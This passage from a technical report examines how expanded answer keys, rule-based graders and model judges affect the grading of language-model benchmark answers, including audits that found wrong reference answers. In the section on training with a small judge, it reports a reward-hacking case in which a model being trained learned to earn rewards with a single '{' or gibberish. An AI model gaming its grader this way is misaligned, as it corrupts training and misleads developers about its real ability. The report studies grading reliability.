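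hybrid FPR = FPR of the rules + (1 − FPR of the rules) × share of the correctly rejected responses that the judge accepts.

The earlier grader has an FNR of 0.10 and an FPR of 0.01. If the judge accepts 90% of the correct responses it receives and 5% of the wrong ones, the hybrid's FNR is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and its FPR is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595.

| True accuracy | Score with rules | Score with hybrid | Responses sent to the judge |
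|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 24.6% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 80.4% | 27.8% |

The hybrid's score is nearly right for the strong model but too high for the weak one, because the weak model gives many more wrong answers that the judge can accept by mistake. With these error rates, the hybrid overrates any model whose true accuracy is below about 86%. It also saves the least money on weak models, because the rules reject most of their responses.

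The hybrid is a good choice when the rules almost never accept a wrong answer. It would not fix the error in Xin's cascade, which accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, because the judge would never receive that response. To catch such errors, the developer has to fix the rule or send accepted responses to the judge as well. An expanded answer key has the same limitation, because new entries can only make the grader accept more responses.

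### Giving the judge an expanded key

A developer could also put the variants in the judge's prompt. If the list already contains an unusual form of the answer, the judge doesn't have to work out the equivalence itself. That should help most with small judges and complicated formulas. Chandak and colleagues recommend a list of reference answers for questions with several different correct answers, where a single reference doesn't give the judge enough information.

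None of the experiments described above compares the same judge's grades on the same responses with a single reference answer and with an expanded key. The gain from training CompassVerifier on variants doesn't show how an expanded key affects grading, because the judge learned general patterns from the variants and was still given ordinary reference answers during the test.

Adding variants may also do some harm. Judges are less accurate without the reference answer, which shows how heavily they rely on it, so a bad variant could lead a judge to accept a response it would otherwise reject. In the question about the television series, a judge that saw only "September 19, 2017" would probably reject September 5, but one that also saw "2017" in the key might not. A list can also be ambiguous. The entries 3 and −1 could mean that either root is enough or that the question asks for both. The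 prompt should therefore label the variants as alternative forms of one answer. A fair test would also include some keys with deliberate errors to measure how often the judge follows those errors.

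## How many correct answers each approach still rejects

Supporters of expansion and of comparison rules disagree about whether a finite list can cover the correct answers that models write. Suppose 60% of the correct responses to a question give √2/2, 20% give 1/√2, 10% give sin 45°, and the rest are split evenly among ten other forms. A key with the first three forms covers 90% of the correct responses, and each further entry adds one percentage point. If the responses were spread evenly over a hundred forms, three entries would cover 3%.

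Which case is closer to the truth depends on how models write their answers. Researchers have collected large sets of correct responses that rule-based graders reject. They did not test an expanded answer key on these responses, but the responses show what such a key would need to include.

### Rejections in mathematics and science

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 responses from four models to test graders. The questions came from four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some for general science questions from a fifth dataset, and largely agreed with GPT-4o.

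Huang and colleagues compared three rule-based graders on responses from one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives the false-negative rates.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The verl grader mostly compares text, while the other two also parse LaTeX. On Skywork-OR1, a set of difficult problems, those two reject a little over half as many correct answers as verl. Their advantage is smaller in general science, where even the best grader rejects 42% of correct responses. If a model answered 60% of those science questions correctly, Math-Verify would score it at about 28%, plus any wrong answers the grader accepted.

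The rate also depends on which model is being graded. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected a larger share of correct responses from the two models that write long chains of reasoning than from the two weaker models. They suggest that the stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to compare using rules. A benchmark that relies on such rules may therefore understate how far its best models are ahead.

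All three graders had a precision of about 0.99 or higher on mathematics, meaning at least about 99% of the responses they accepted were correct. In general science, Math-Verify's precision was 0.98. High precision doesn't guarantee an equally low false-positive rate, because wrong responses may be scarce. For example, if 80% of the responses to Skywork-OR1 were correct, Math-Verify's results there would imply that it accepted about 4% of the wrong ones.

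### What the 38.5% figure measures

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. A rule-based grader called Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 of the responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models reviewed these rejected responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers manually checked 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models' judgment on one.

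The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in total, so the 87,000 mistaken rejections were roughly 9% of all responses. The grader accepted at most about 775,000 responses, so at most 862,000 were correct, including the 87,000 it rejected. The estimated false-negative rate is therefore about 10% or more, which is similar to the rates that Huang and colleagues found in mathematics.

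*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based grader that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. The paper also compares a rule-based grader with a model judge on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi cite the following error rates from it. The last two columns apply these rates to a hypothetical model that answers 80% of questions correctly.

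| Grader | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Measured accuracy | Responses misgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% | 71.7% | 8.3% |
| Model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 73.8% | 19.7% |

The judge's score is closer to 80%, but only because the wrong answers it accepts partly offset the correct answers it rejects. It misgrades more than twice as many responses as the rules do, and it also rejects more correct answers. The judge in *Return of EM*, however, rejected far fewer correct answers than any of the answer keys did. Whether a judge reduces false negatives therefore depends on the judge and the questions.

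### Sending rejected answers to a small judge

Huang and colleagues also measured how many mistaken rejections a judge could correct. They tested judges alone and as a second stage after Math-Verify. The table shows false-negative rates for two 1.5-billion-parameter judges: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model, and general-verifier, which another team had trained to grade answers.

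| Grader | MATH | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 4.9% | 12.3% |
| General model alone | 22.0% | 27.9% |
| Math-Verify, then general model | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Trained judge alone | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Math-Verify, then trained judge | 0.4% | 2.4% |

On its own, the general model did worse than the rules. Huang and colleagues observed that small models can overthink simple cases that the rules handle easily. The trained judge did much better. Part of its advantage may come from its prompt, which included the question, while the general model's prompt contained only the two answers. Adding the trained judge to Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1 reduced precision slightly, from 98.8% to 98.0%.

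Xu and colleagues built a similar second stage. Their judge, also called TinyV, has 1.5 billion parameters and checks only the responses that Prime Verifier rejects. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half correct and half wrong. Some were real responses. For the others, Qwen2.5-72B wrote alternative forms of correct answers, which language models then checked.

#### Effects on training

False negatives can stop a model from learning anything from a question in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues used a common method, GRPO, which generates several responses to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If the grader rejects all the responses, they have the same score, so none is rewarded. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every response to about half of the questions. Language models rechecked the responses and rejected every one for only 35% of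 the questions.

Training with TinyV raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 57.2% to 60.0%. The largest gain was on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to grade, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Some other scores fell by about a point. The gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set, because Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 questions that they knew had produced false negatives. TinyV added 6% to the training time. A version of TinyV that wrote out its reasoning performed about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

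In Huang and colleagues' training experiments, adding the small general model to Math-Verify raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. But a judge that corrects more mistaken rejections in a test can be worse for training. When Huang and colleagues trained the same small model to grade answers, the share of mistaken rejections it corrected rose from 49% to 62%. After about 450 training steps with this judge, the model being trained had learned to earn rewards with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish. Its best average score was 55.6%, 0.6 percentage points higher than with Math-Verify alone.

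An exact-match key would reject "{" and gibberish, which is an advantage over such a judge. But neither team trained a model with an expanded key, so it is unclear how much of a second-stage judge's gain such a key could provide.

### Which causes a longer key can fix

Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the mistaken rejections into seven classes and 31 subtypes. The most common class was differences in language, where the reference answer or the response contained words. Formatting came second and notation third. The other classes were equivalent expressions, numerical forms, sets and lists, and the choice of symbols.

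These classes describe how two answers differ, but developers also need to know how to fix the problem, so the table lists suggested fixes for some typical cases. The angle example comes from Huang and colleagues, and the others come from Xu and colleagues.

| Reference answer | Response | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Longer key |
| A stopped clock shows the correct time more often. | stopped | Longer key |
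| π/4 | 45° | Longer key |
| log 2/(log 2 − log 3) | −ln 2/(ln 3 − ln 2) | Symbolic comparison |
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | The same pairs in another order | Comparison as sets |
| A family of solutions ending in + πk | The same family with nπ | Special rule or model judge |
| f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x | Better cleaning |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Numerical tolerance, if the question allows rounding |

#### Notation, synonyms and units

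A longer key works well when an answer has a few conventional forms that a grader wouldn't recognize as equivalent. Someone who reads the question about clocks can easily add "stopped" or "the stopped clock". The same applies to an angle in degrees and radians, or a ratio written as 2:1 and 2/1.

Some reference answers are so long that it is better to replace them. One in *TinyV* is a full sentence giving the rent of two types of room as 240 and 210 yuan. A response could word that sentence in many ways, so a developer could instead store the two labelled amounts and have a program compare each one.

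#### Extraction, families of solutions and rearrangements

No answer key can help if the grader fails to find the answer in the response. Xu and colleagues included only responses with a boxed answer, so their 38.5% figure leaves out most failures of this kind.

A key also can't list every way to write an infinite family of solutions. The solutions of tan x = 1 are π/4 + kπ for every integer k, but a response can use any letter for k and can start from 5π/4 or −3π/4. Integrals cause a similar problem. Both sin²x + C and −cos²x + C are correct answers to the integral of 2 sin x cos x, because C can be any constant. A program that treats C as the same number in both and subtracts the second from the first gets 1 instead of 0, so it rejects a correct answer. It has to differentiate both answers or leave the decision to a model judge.

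With formulas, it is hard to predict which rearrangements models will write. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is Cₙ⁴, the number of ways to choose four things from n. The response, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, is equal to it. A developer could add that product to the key, but another model might multiply it out to get (n⁴ − 6n³ + 11n² − 6n)/24.

An expanded key would be more useful here with a symbolic grader than with exact match. If the grader can't parse Cₙ⁴, the language model only has to add one variant written as an ordinary product. The grader can then match the multiplied-out polynomial and other rearrangements without a separate entry for each.

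#### Spaces, punctuation and rounding

Code that cleans up answers is the better fix for differences in spaces, punctuation and LaTeX commands. Spaces and punctuation caused most of one Math-Verify configuration's failures on Xin's constructed rewrites. Formatting is the second most common cause of mistaken rejections in *TinyV*, so better cleaning could probably prevent many of them on real responses too.

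A benchmark needs a rule for how much answers may be rounded. Xu and colleagues count 85.71 as correct for 600/7, and 1.3% as correct for 1.27%. If exact answers were required, both would be wrong, and fewer than 38.5% of the rejections would be mistakes.

### Repeated rejections of the same question

The 87,000 mistaken rejections in *TinyV* involved only about 40,000 questions. Xu and colleagues collected four responses to each question, so Prime Verifier wrongly rejected an average of 2.2 out of four on the affected questions. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which grading failures were also correlated among eight responses to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

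This clustering is encouraging for expansion because several responses to a question may use the same missing form, and one new entry would then recover all of them. But the responses may also use different forms and fail because the reference answer is written in a way that almost no response would match. The published counts don't distinguish these cases. A researcher could distinguish them by grouping the 87,000 responses by question and form, then checking how many a model-written key would match.

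Missing forms can also mislead researchers who need wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad training labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct but had been rejected because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

### Equivalent answers in VeriFree

One training experiment did add equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, developed VeriFree, a training method that doesn't need a grader. The model writes its reasoning, and the software then calculates how probable the model finds the reference answer as the next text:

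reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning).

The reward is too low when the model's reasoning leads to the right result but the model is more likely to write it in a different form from the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "1/2", and the model gives "1/2" a probability of 0.3 and "0.5" a probability of 0.6. The reward is 0.3, although the model would answer correctly at least 90% of the time. Adding up the probabilities of all the stored forms would raise the reward to 0.9.

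To collect equivalent answers, Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-12k, a set of about 12,000 competition problems, using a rule-based grader. They had this model answer the same problems and kept the answers that Math-Verify accepted. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with VeriFree twice, once with the original reference answers and once with the equivalent answers added. Adding the equivalent answers led to what they call "slight performance improvements" on four mathematics benchmarks.

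This is weak evidence against expanding answer keys for grading. A model in training can learn to write answers the way the dataset does, and VeriFree directly encourages this by making the reference answer more probable, so there is less need to add other forms of the answer to the key. A finished model can't adapt to the answer key when it is tested on a benchmark.

The experiment is also limited because Zhou and colleagues kept only answers that Math-Verify accepted, so the set excludes any correct form that Math-Verify rejects. Such forms may include answers with non-standard formatting and answers to problems with several solutions, according to *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). Training with the rule-based grader had probably also made the 8-billion-parameter model less likely to produce them.

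A key made from these answers could help a grader that only compares text, but it couldn't correct Math-Verify's false negatives, because Math-Verify already accepts every entry in the key. To find missing forms, a developer needs people or a different grader to identify the correct answers among the rejected responses, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Expected coverage by type of answer

None of these studies measured key coverage separately for each type of answer, so the expectations below are inferences from why answers are rejected and how many forms each type allows.

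Integers should have the highest coverage. After cleaning code removes spaces and commas, 2700 will appear as plain digits in most responses, and a few more entries in the key can cover words and scientific notation. But simple numerical comparison already recognises most of these forms, so a longer key adds little. The main exceptions are large counts, which a model may leave as a power or a factorial.

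Coverage should vary most for closed-form expressions, which are exact answers built from numbers, variables and standard functions. Models probably write a constant such as √2/2 in only a few ways, so a short key could cover most correct responses. A formula with several variables and terms can be written in far more ways, and any list will miss some of them. A developer should use symbolic comparison for such formulas and add new entries only for notation that the comparison program can't parse.

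For physical quantities, a key can cover the common units and their spellings, but it will cover fewer of the correct numbers if models round at different steps of a calculation. Coverage should therefore be high for exact values and much lower for calculated ones, unless the grader also allows a numerical tolerance. The high false-negative rates in general science don't test this prediction, because Huang and colleagues didn't separate quantities from answers in words.

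Answer keys work well for phrases that are names but not for explanations. The best evidence on names and other short factual answers is still *Return of EM*, where the best model-written key removed about half of the wrongful rejections. Technical terms with a few accepted synonyms should behave similarly. When the answer is a sentence that explains a cause or describes a procedure, even a long list will probably cover few of the correct wordings, so a model judge is the better choice.

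## How generated variants create or hide grading errors

A wrong response can match any entry in an answer key. The risk grows when a language model writes the entries, because it may produce an expression that looks like the reference answer but means something slightly different. Lee and colleagues saw this on Natural Questions, where grading with keys written from a bare instruction agreed with human grading less often than grading with the original key did.

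### Variants that change the meaning

Each variant below looks enough like its reference answer that a hurried reader could approve it. The last column gives a wrong or inadequate response that a grader using the expanded key would accept.

| Question | Reference answer | Variant | Response now accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far is the point x from 0 on the number line? | √(x²) | x | x, which is negative if x is −3 |
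| Solve x² = 9. | ±3 | 3 | 3, which leaves out −3 |
| What is the exact probability? | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33, which is 1% too low |
| Exactly how long is a path made of a line of length 1 and a semicircle of radius 1? | 1 + π | 1 + 3.14 | 1 + 3.14, which is about 0.0016 too low |
| Which soil organisms turn nitrogen gas into ammonia? | nitrogen-fixing bacteria | bacteria | bacteria, which is too vague |

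These variants do more damage than a random slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, because the tested models are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, a model writing the key and a model answering the question can both easily forget that x can be negative.

A rounded variant can also widen a numerical tolerance. Suppose a grader allows an error of 1% and the reference answer is 1/3. It rejects a response of 0.327, which is 1.9% too low. If the answer key also contains 0.33, the grader accepts the same response because it is only 0.9% below 0.33.

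Some loss of detail is deliberate. Lee and colleagues list "specificity" among the ways correct answers vary, and give the example of a city with a stored population of 120,762 and a response of "about 120,000". Accepting that response is reasonable for a casual question about a city's size, but accepting a rounded answer to a counting problem would be a mistake. A model that has learned from such examples to round populations may round other numbers too.

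### How the risk adds up

Suppose each variant has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that a key with five variants contains at least one bad entry is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ = 1 − 0.904 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

The table gives the same calculation for other error rates and lengths.

| Chance that a variant is wrong | 3 variants | 5 variants | 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
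| 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% |

The 2% is only an illustration. For comparison, a model classified about 5% of the paraphrased translations in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* as having changed the meaning, but translations are much longer than most math answers.

Errors in generated variants are probably not independent. One model usually writes all the variants for a question in a single reply, so if it misreads the question, several of them may be wrong in the same way. A bad example in the prompt can also affect many keys, as happened with the shortened dates in *Return of EM*. For a benchmark with 500 questions and five variants each, a 2% error rate means about 50 bad entries. If the errors are independent, they affect about 48 questions. If all five variants of a question are always wrong together, the errors affect only 10 questions,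 but a wrong response to one of those questions can match any of five bad entries.

A bad entry changes a score only if some model gives that answer. Suppose 9.6% of the questions have a bad entry, and wrong responses are spread evenly over the questions. The false-positive rate rises by about 0.5 percentage points if one in 20 wrong responses to those questions matches the bad entry, and by 4.8 points if half do.

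Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark of questions about images. When two of the models both gave answers that differed from the key, they chose the same option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers among the questions reduced this to 26–27%. Matches should be rarer when models write their own answers, because more wrong answers are possible. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that no model will give the same wrong answer as a plausible bad variant.

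### Short entries and containment match

Containment match searches the whole response, so short entries can match wrong answers. If the reference answer is "two" and the model adds "2", the grader accepts 12, 20 and 2,000, as well as any response that mentions "step 2" in its working.

A developer can require that no letter or digit appear directly before or after the stored answer. If the stored answer is 2, this rule rejects 12 but still accepts −2, 2.5 and 2/3, because minus signs, decimal points and slashes are neither letters nor digits.

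The bare number 6.79 in the torque key causes the same problem, because it also accepts 16.79 N·m and 6.79 kN·m. Similarly, the entry "bacteria" accepts "denitrifying bacteria", which return nitrogen to the air instead of turning it into ammonia, and the entry "no" accepts any response containing "know" or "cannot".

Each of these variants may be correct, so checking them one by one against the reference answer won't reveal the problem. The developer has to test the key together with the grader. Extracting the final answer and comparing all of it with the stored forms avoids most of these errors, but it brings back the extraction failures that containment was meant to prevent.

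### Forms that the question forbids

A question might ask for 0.75 as a fraction in lowest terms, with 3/4 as the reference answer. A language model asked for equivalent forms could easily write 6/8, 75/100 and 0.75. All three equal 3/4, so they pass a symbolic check, but none is a fraction in lowest terms. If the model being graded copied 0.75 from the question, it would get full credit.

A program can remove variants that already appear in the question, which would catch 0.75 but not 6/8. To remove the others, it must be given the form the question requires. The same is true of significant figures. If a question requires three and the answer is 9.81, both 9.8 and 9.807 are in the wrong form.

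### Wrong reference answers

Expansion assumes that the reference answer is right. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts, concerns the angles between four stars as two observers see them. It asks for

(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄),

where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ is the angle between stars 3 and 4. The stored answer is −√2. That can't be right, because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative. An expert reviewer for Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found a mistake in the final arithmetic. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

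Suppose the reference answer is −√2, but the correct answer is 2 − √2. A model asked to expand the reference answer might write −2/√2, −√8/2 and −1.41421356. The first two are exactly equal to −√2, and the third agrees with it to eight decimal places. The grader still rejects 2 − √2, and it now accepts the wrong answer in more forms. If the model sees the question, it might solve the problem and offer 2 − √2 as a variant, but a program that compares every variant with the reference answer would then delete it. The developer should therefore read the deleted variants, since the reference answer may be wrong if several of them agree with each other.

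An incomplete reference answer causes similar grading errors. Ballon and colleagues describe a problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The benchmark lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals. But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a general condition covering all the solutions. The model judge GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to treat the reference answer as correct and rejected the response, while a weaker judge accepted it.

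A judge that sometimes overrules a wrong reference answer might do so less often if it were given the same error in five forms. The judge would then reject correct responses more consistently. Ballon and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave each judge only one reference answer.

### How often the benchmark is at fault

A correct answer may be rejected because the key is wrong or because the grader doesn't recognise an equivalent form, and these errors need different repairs. Stanford AI Lab separates ambiguous questions and incorrect keys from grading issues, such as a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". Adding "$4.00" to the key fixes the grading issue if 4 is correct, but if the correct answer is 5, it adds a second wrong answer to the key.

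Ansari and colleagues made a similar distinction in an audit of physics benchmarks. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four benchmarks, and physicists reviewed the 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected the model's answers.

| Benchmark | Flawed question or reference answer | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
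| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

More variants could fix at most the 95 grader errors, or 38% of the rejections. They could help on PHYBench, where the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. On Humanity's Last Exam, they could help with at most 4 of the 98 rejections.

Even some of the 95 would be awkward to fix with a longer key. In one four-part PRISM-Physics question about a diver, the grader rejected a response that matched the reference answer in all four parts, apart from small differences in notation. If each part had only three acceptable forms, a key of complete answers would need 3⁴ = 81 entries, compared with 12 if the parts were graded separately.

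The audit doesn't estimate how common each kind of error is in ordinary grading, because the physicists reviewed only rejected answers. For two of the benchmarks, the model also had to fail up to five times before a question qualified. The first column combines wrong reference answers with questions that nobody could answer as written. One of these unanswerable questions asks for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data.

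#### FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, after a human review, a June update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

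The 42% includes errors in both reference answers and problem statements, and Epoch AI doesn't say how many were in each, so the rate of wrong reference answers is unknown. Few of the errors are likely to be about surface form, because models submit their answers as Python objects, so spelling and typesetting hardly matter. Writing five forms of each reference answer would have done little to fix these problems.

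#### MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark with more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of them. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models chose the same option on 69 questions where the key gave a different one. Reviewers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and the reviewers chose a different option for the other.

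One of the wrong keys was for a question about an American who buys an entertainment system made in China. The stored answer was that both US net exports and GDP fall. The models' answer was that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

The 63 wrong keys are about 1.2% of the questions tested, which is a minimum for the benchmark's error rate. The rate of 63 out of 69 would overstate it, because the 69 questions were selected for having a key that every model disagreed with. An earlier review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, including unclear wording. Responses to MMLU only have to name an option, so none of the 63 errors comes from failing to recognise an equivalent form of an answer.

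#### TheoPhysEval

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the solutions. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. The researchers at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each time, the agent's answer matched the corrected one.

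To avoid disputes over equivalence, Chandra and colleagues gave numerical values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number instead of a formula. This removed most differences in form, but it couldn't protect the benchmark from a wrong solution.

It also left two problems in which the question didn't fully specify the conventions. The researchers widened the key for these to accept the conventions the agents had used. Different conventions can give different numbers, so the added answers aren't just other forms of the same answer. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about a magnetic model in which two common definitions of spin give energies that differ by a factor of four. A key based on the conventions used in one set of runs may reject a later model's answer that uses another reasonable convention. Stating the convention in the question, as Ansari and colleagues' reviewers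 did, avoids this.

#### Unclear questions and second answers

Unclear questions may be more common than plainly wrong keys. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit medical questions, including 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then examined every objection. After this review, 60 of the 445 questions still had a problem. The auditor rated 39 as ambiguous or flawed, 15 as having another equally defensible answer, four as having a wrong key, and two as having an outdated key. Doctors had not yet reviewed these ratings.

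The key needs to include the second answer for the 15 questions that have one, but rewriting the reference answer wouldn't supply it. Someone has to solve each problem again and notice that another answer is possible.

### When errors cancel

A developer may judge an expanded key by whether it produces a believable score. That is risky, because false positives can make up for false negatives. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the grader has a false-negative rate of 0.06 and a false-positive rate of 0.24. For 1,000 responses, the results are:

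| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 800 correct responses | 752 | 48 |
| 200 wrong responses | 48 | 152 |

The grader accepts 800 responses, so the measured accuracy is exactly 80%. But it has graded 96 responses wrongly, or 9.6% of the total.

Expansion could produce this result if the extractor is broken. Suppose the extractor finds no answer in 48 of the correct responses, and the original key accepts no wrong ones. The score is 75.2%. The developer knows from a hand-marked sample that it should be about 80%, and asks a language model for more variants. The new variants can't help with the 48 correct responses, because the grader has no extracted answer to compare with them. But some of the variants are wrong and match 48 wrong responses. The score rises to 80%, so the developer concludes that the key was too short and doesn't fix the extractor.

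A correct variant can also hide a fault in the grader. Suppose the parser drops the degree sign in sin 45°. Adding "sin 45°" to one question's key fixes the grading of that question, because the grader can now match the text without calculating. The parser still misreads angles in every question whose key lacks such an entry, and the developer has lost one of the clues that would have revealed the fault.

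To find errors that cancel out, the developer has to compare the grader with a human on individual responses. In the example above, a sample of 200 would contain about 19 disagreements, even though the two totals are almost the same.

A long key might also give developers less reason to read rejected responses. That would be a serious loss, because reading them is how researchers found many of the wrong reference answers described above. This concern is untested, since none of these studies compared what developers did before and after expanding a key.

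A better key could also make flawed questions and reference answers easier to find, if developers keep reading the rejections. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, these flaws caused 143 of the 250 rejections, or 57%. If a perfect key had removed all 95 grader errors, the flaws would have accounted for 143 of the remaining 155, or 92%.

### Whether filters and human review are enough

Supporters of expansion can reply that variants can be checked before use. This works well for variants that change a mathematical value, since numerical checks catch most of them. If a filter caught 90% of the bad variants in the earlier calculation, the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one bad entry among five would fall from 9.6% to about 1%.

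The filter also has to test how the grader uses each entry. When Zhao and colleagues add a rule to their grader, they test it on wrong answers that differ from correct ones in a detail such as the sign, the unit or the endpoint of an interval. A developer could test a key the same way. If the key contains 2, the grader should reject 12, −2 and 2/3. If it contains 6.79, the grader should reject 16.79 N·m and 6.79 kN·m.

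When answers are in words, the filter is usually another language model, and agreement between models is imperfect evidence of correctness. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight model-written answers to a medical question often agreed from the start. On three benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to argue against the shared answer changed none of the 746 tested. Showing it evidence against the answer overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers, but also 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones.

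Checking whether two phrases mean the same thing is easier than answering a medical question, so a filter should make fewer mistakes than this. Some of the apparent errors may also come from mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys. Still, the results are a reason to show the filtering model a textbook definition or a worked solution instead of asking it again.

Checking for agreement among models also misses many wrong reference answers. EconoTimes reports that Yue and Vance's sample included 85 reference answers that earlier reviewers had corrected. All 12 models disagreed with the uncorrected answer in only 34 of these cases, so a search based on unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51 (60%).

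Human reviewers can use the question as well as the variants, but they need enough time and expertise. Ballon and colleagues describe a response that gave ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The reference answer is the sum of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1, for i from 1 to n. At n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the response gives 20/3, which also rounds up to 7. Checking a few values like this is easy, but two expert mathematicians used a group of language models to help verify that the two expressions agree for every n.

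Experts can disagree about simpler cases too. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, two physicists independently reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers. They disagreed on 56 of them (29%) about whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault, and a third review settled each one. Reviewers would probably agree more often on whether a single variant is acceptable, because that is a narrower question.

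Reviewing only the variants also leaves wrong reference answers in place. Ballon and colleagues had a mathematician check twice that each of the 4,428 problems in their benchmark was solvable and suitable for automatic grading, but these checks did not cover the reference answers. When they later examined 100 responses on which two judges disagreed, they found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three poorly posed problems whose ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them.

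A developer with limited time should therefore check the reference answers before generating any variants, starting with the questions that nearly every model fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question in a set of statistics exams that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The developer can narrow the search further by looking for questions on which nearly every model chooses the same "wrong" option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and all of them failed 160. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of those the key was wrong or the question had more than one correct option.

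## What expansion does to measured accuracy and model comparisons

Adding entries to an answer key can't lower a model's score, so a higher score after expansion isn't evidence that the key has improved. The new entries may match correct responses, wrong ones or both, and they may match one model's responses more often than another's.

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test, because researchers can rewrite the wrong options as well as the correct one.

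### Models that should know the same things

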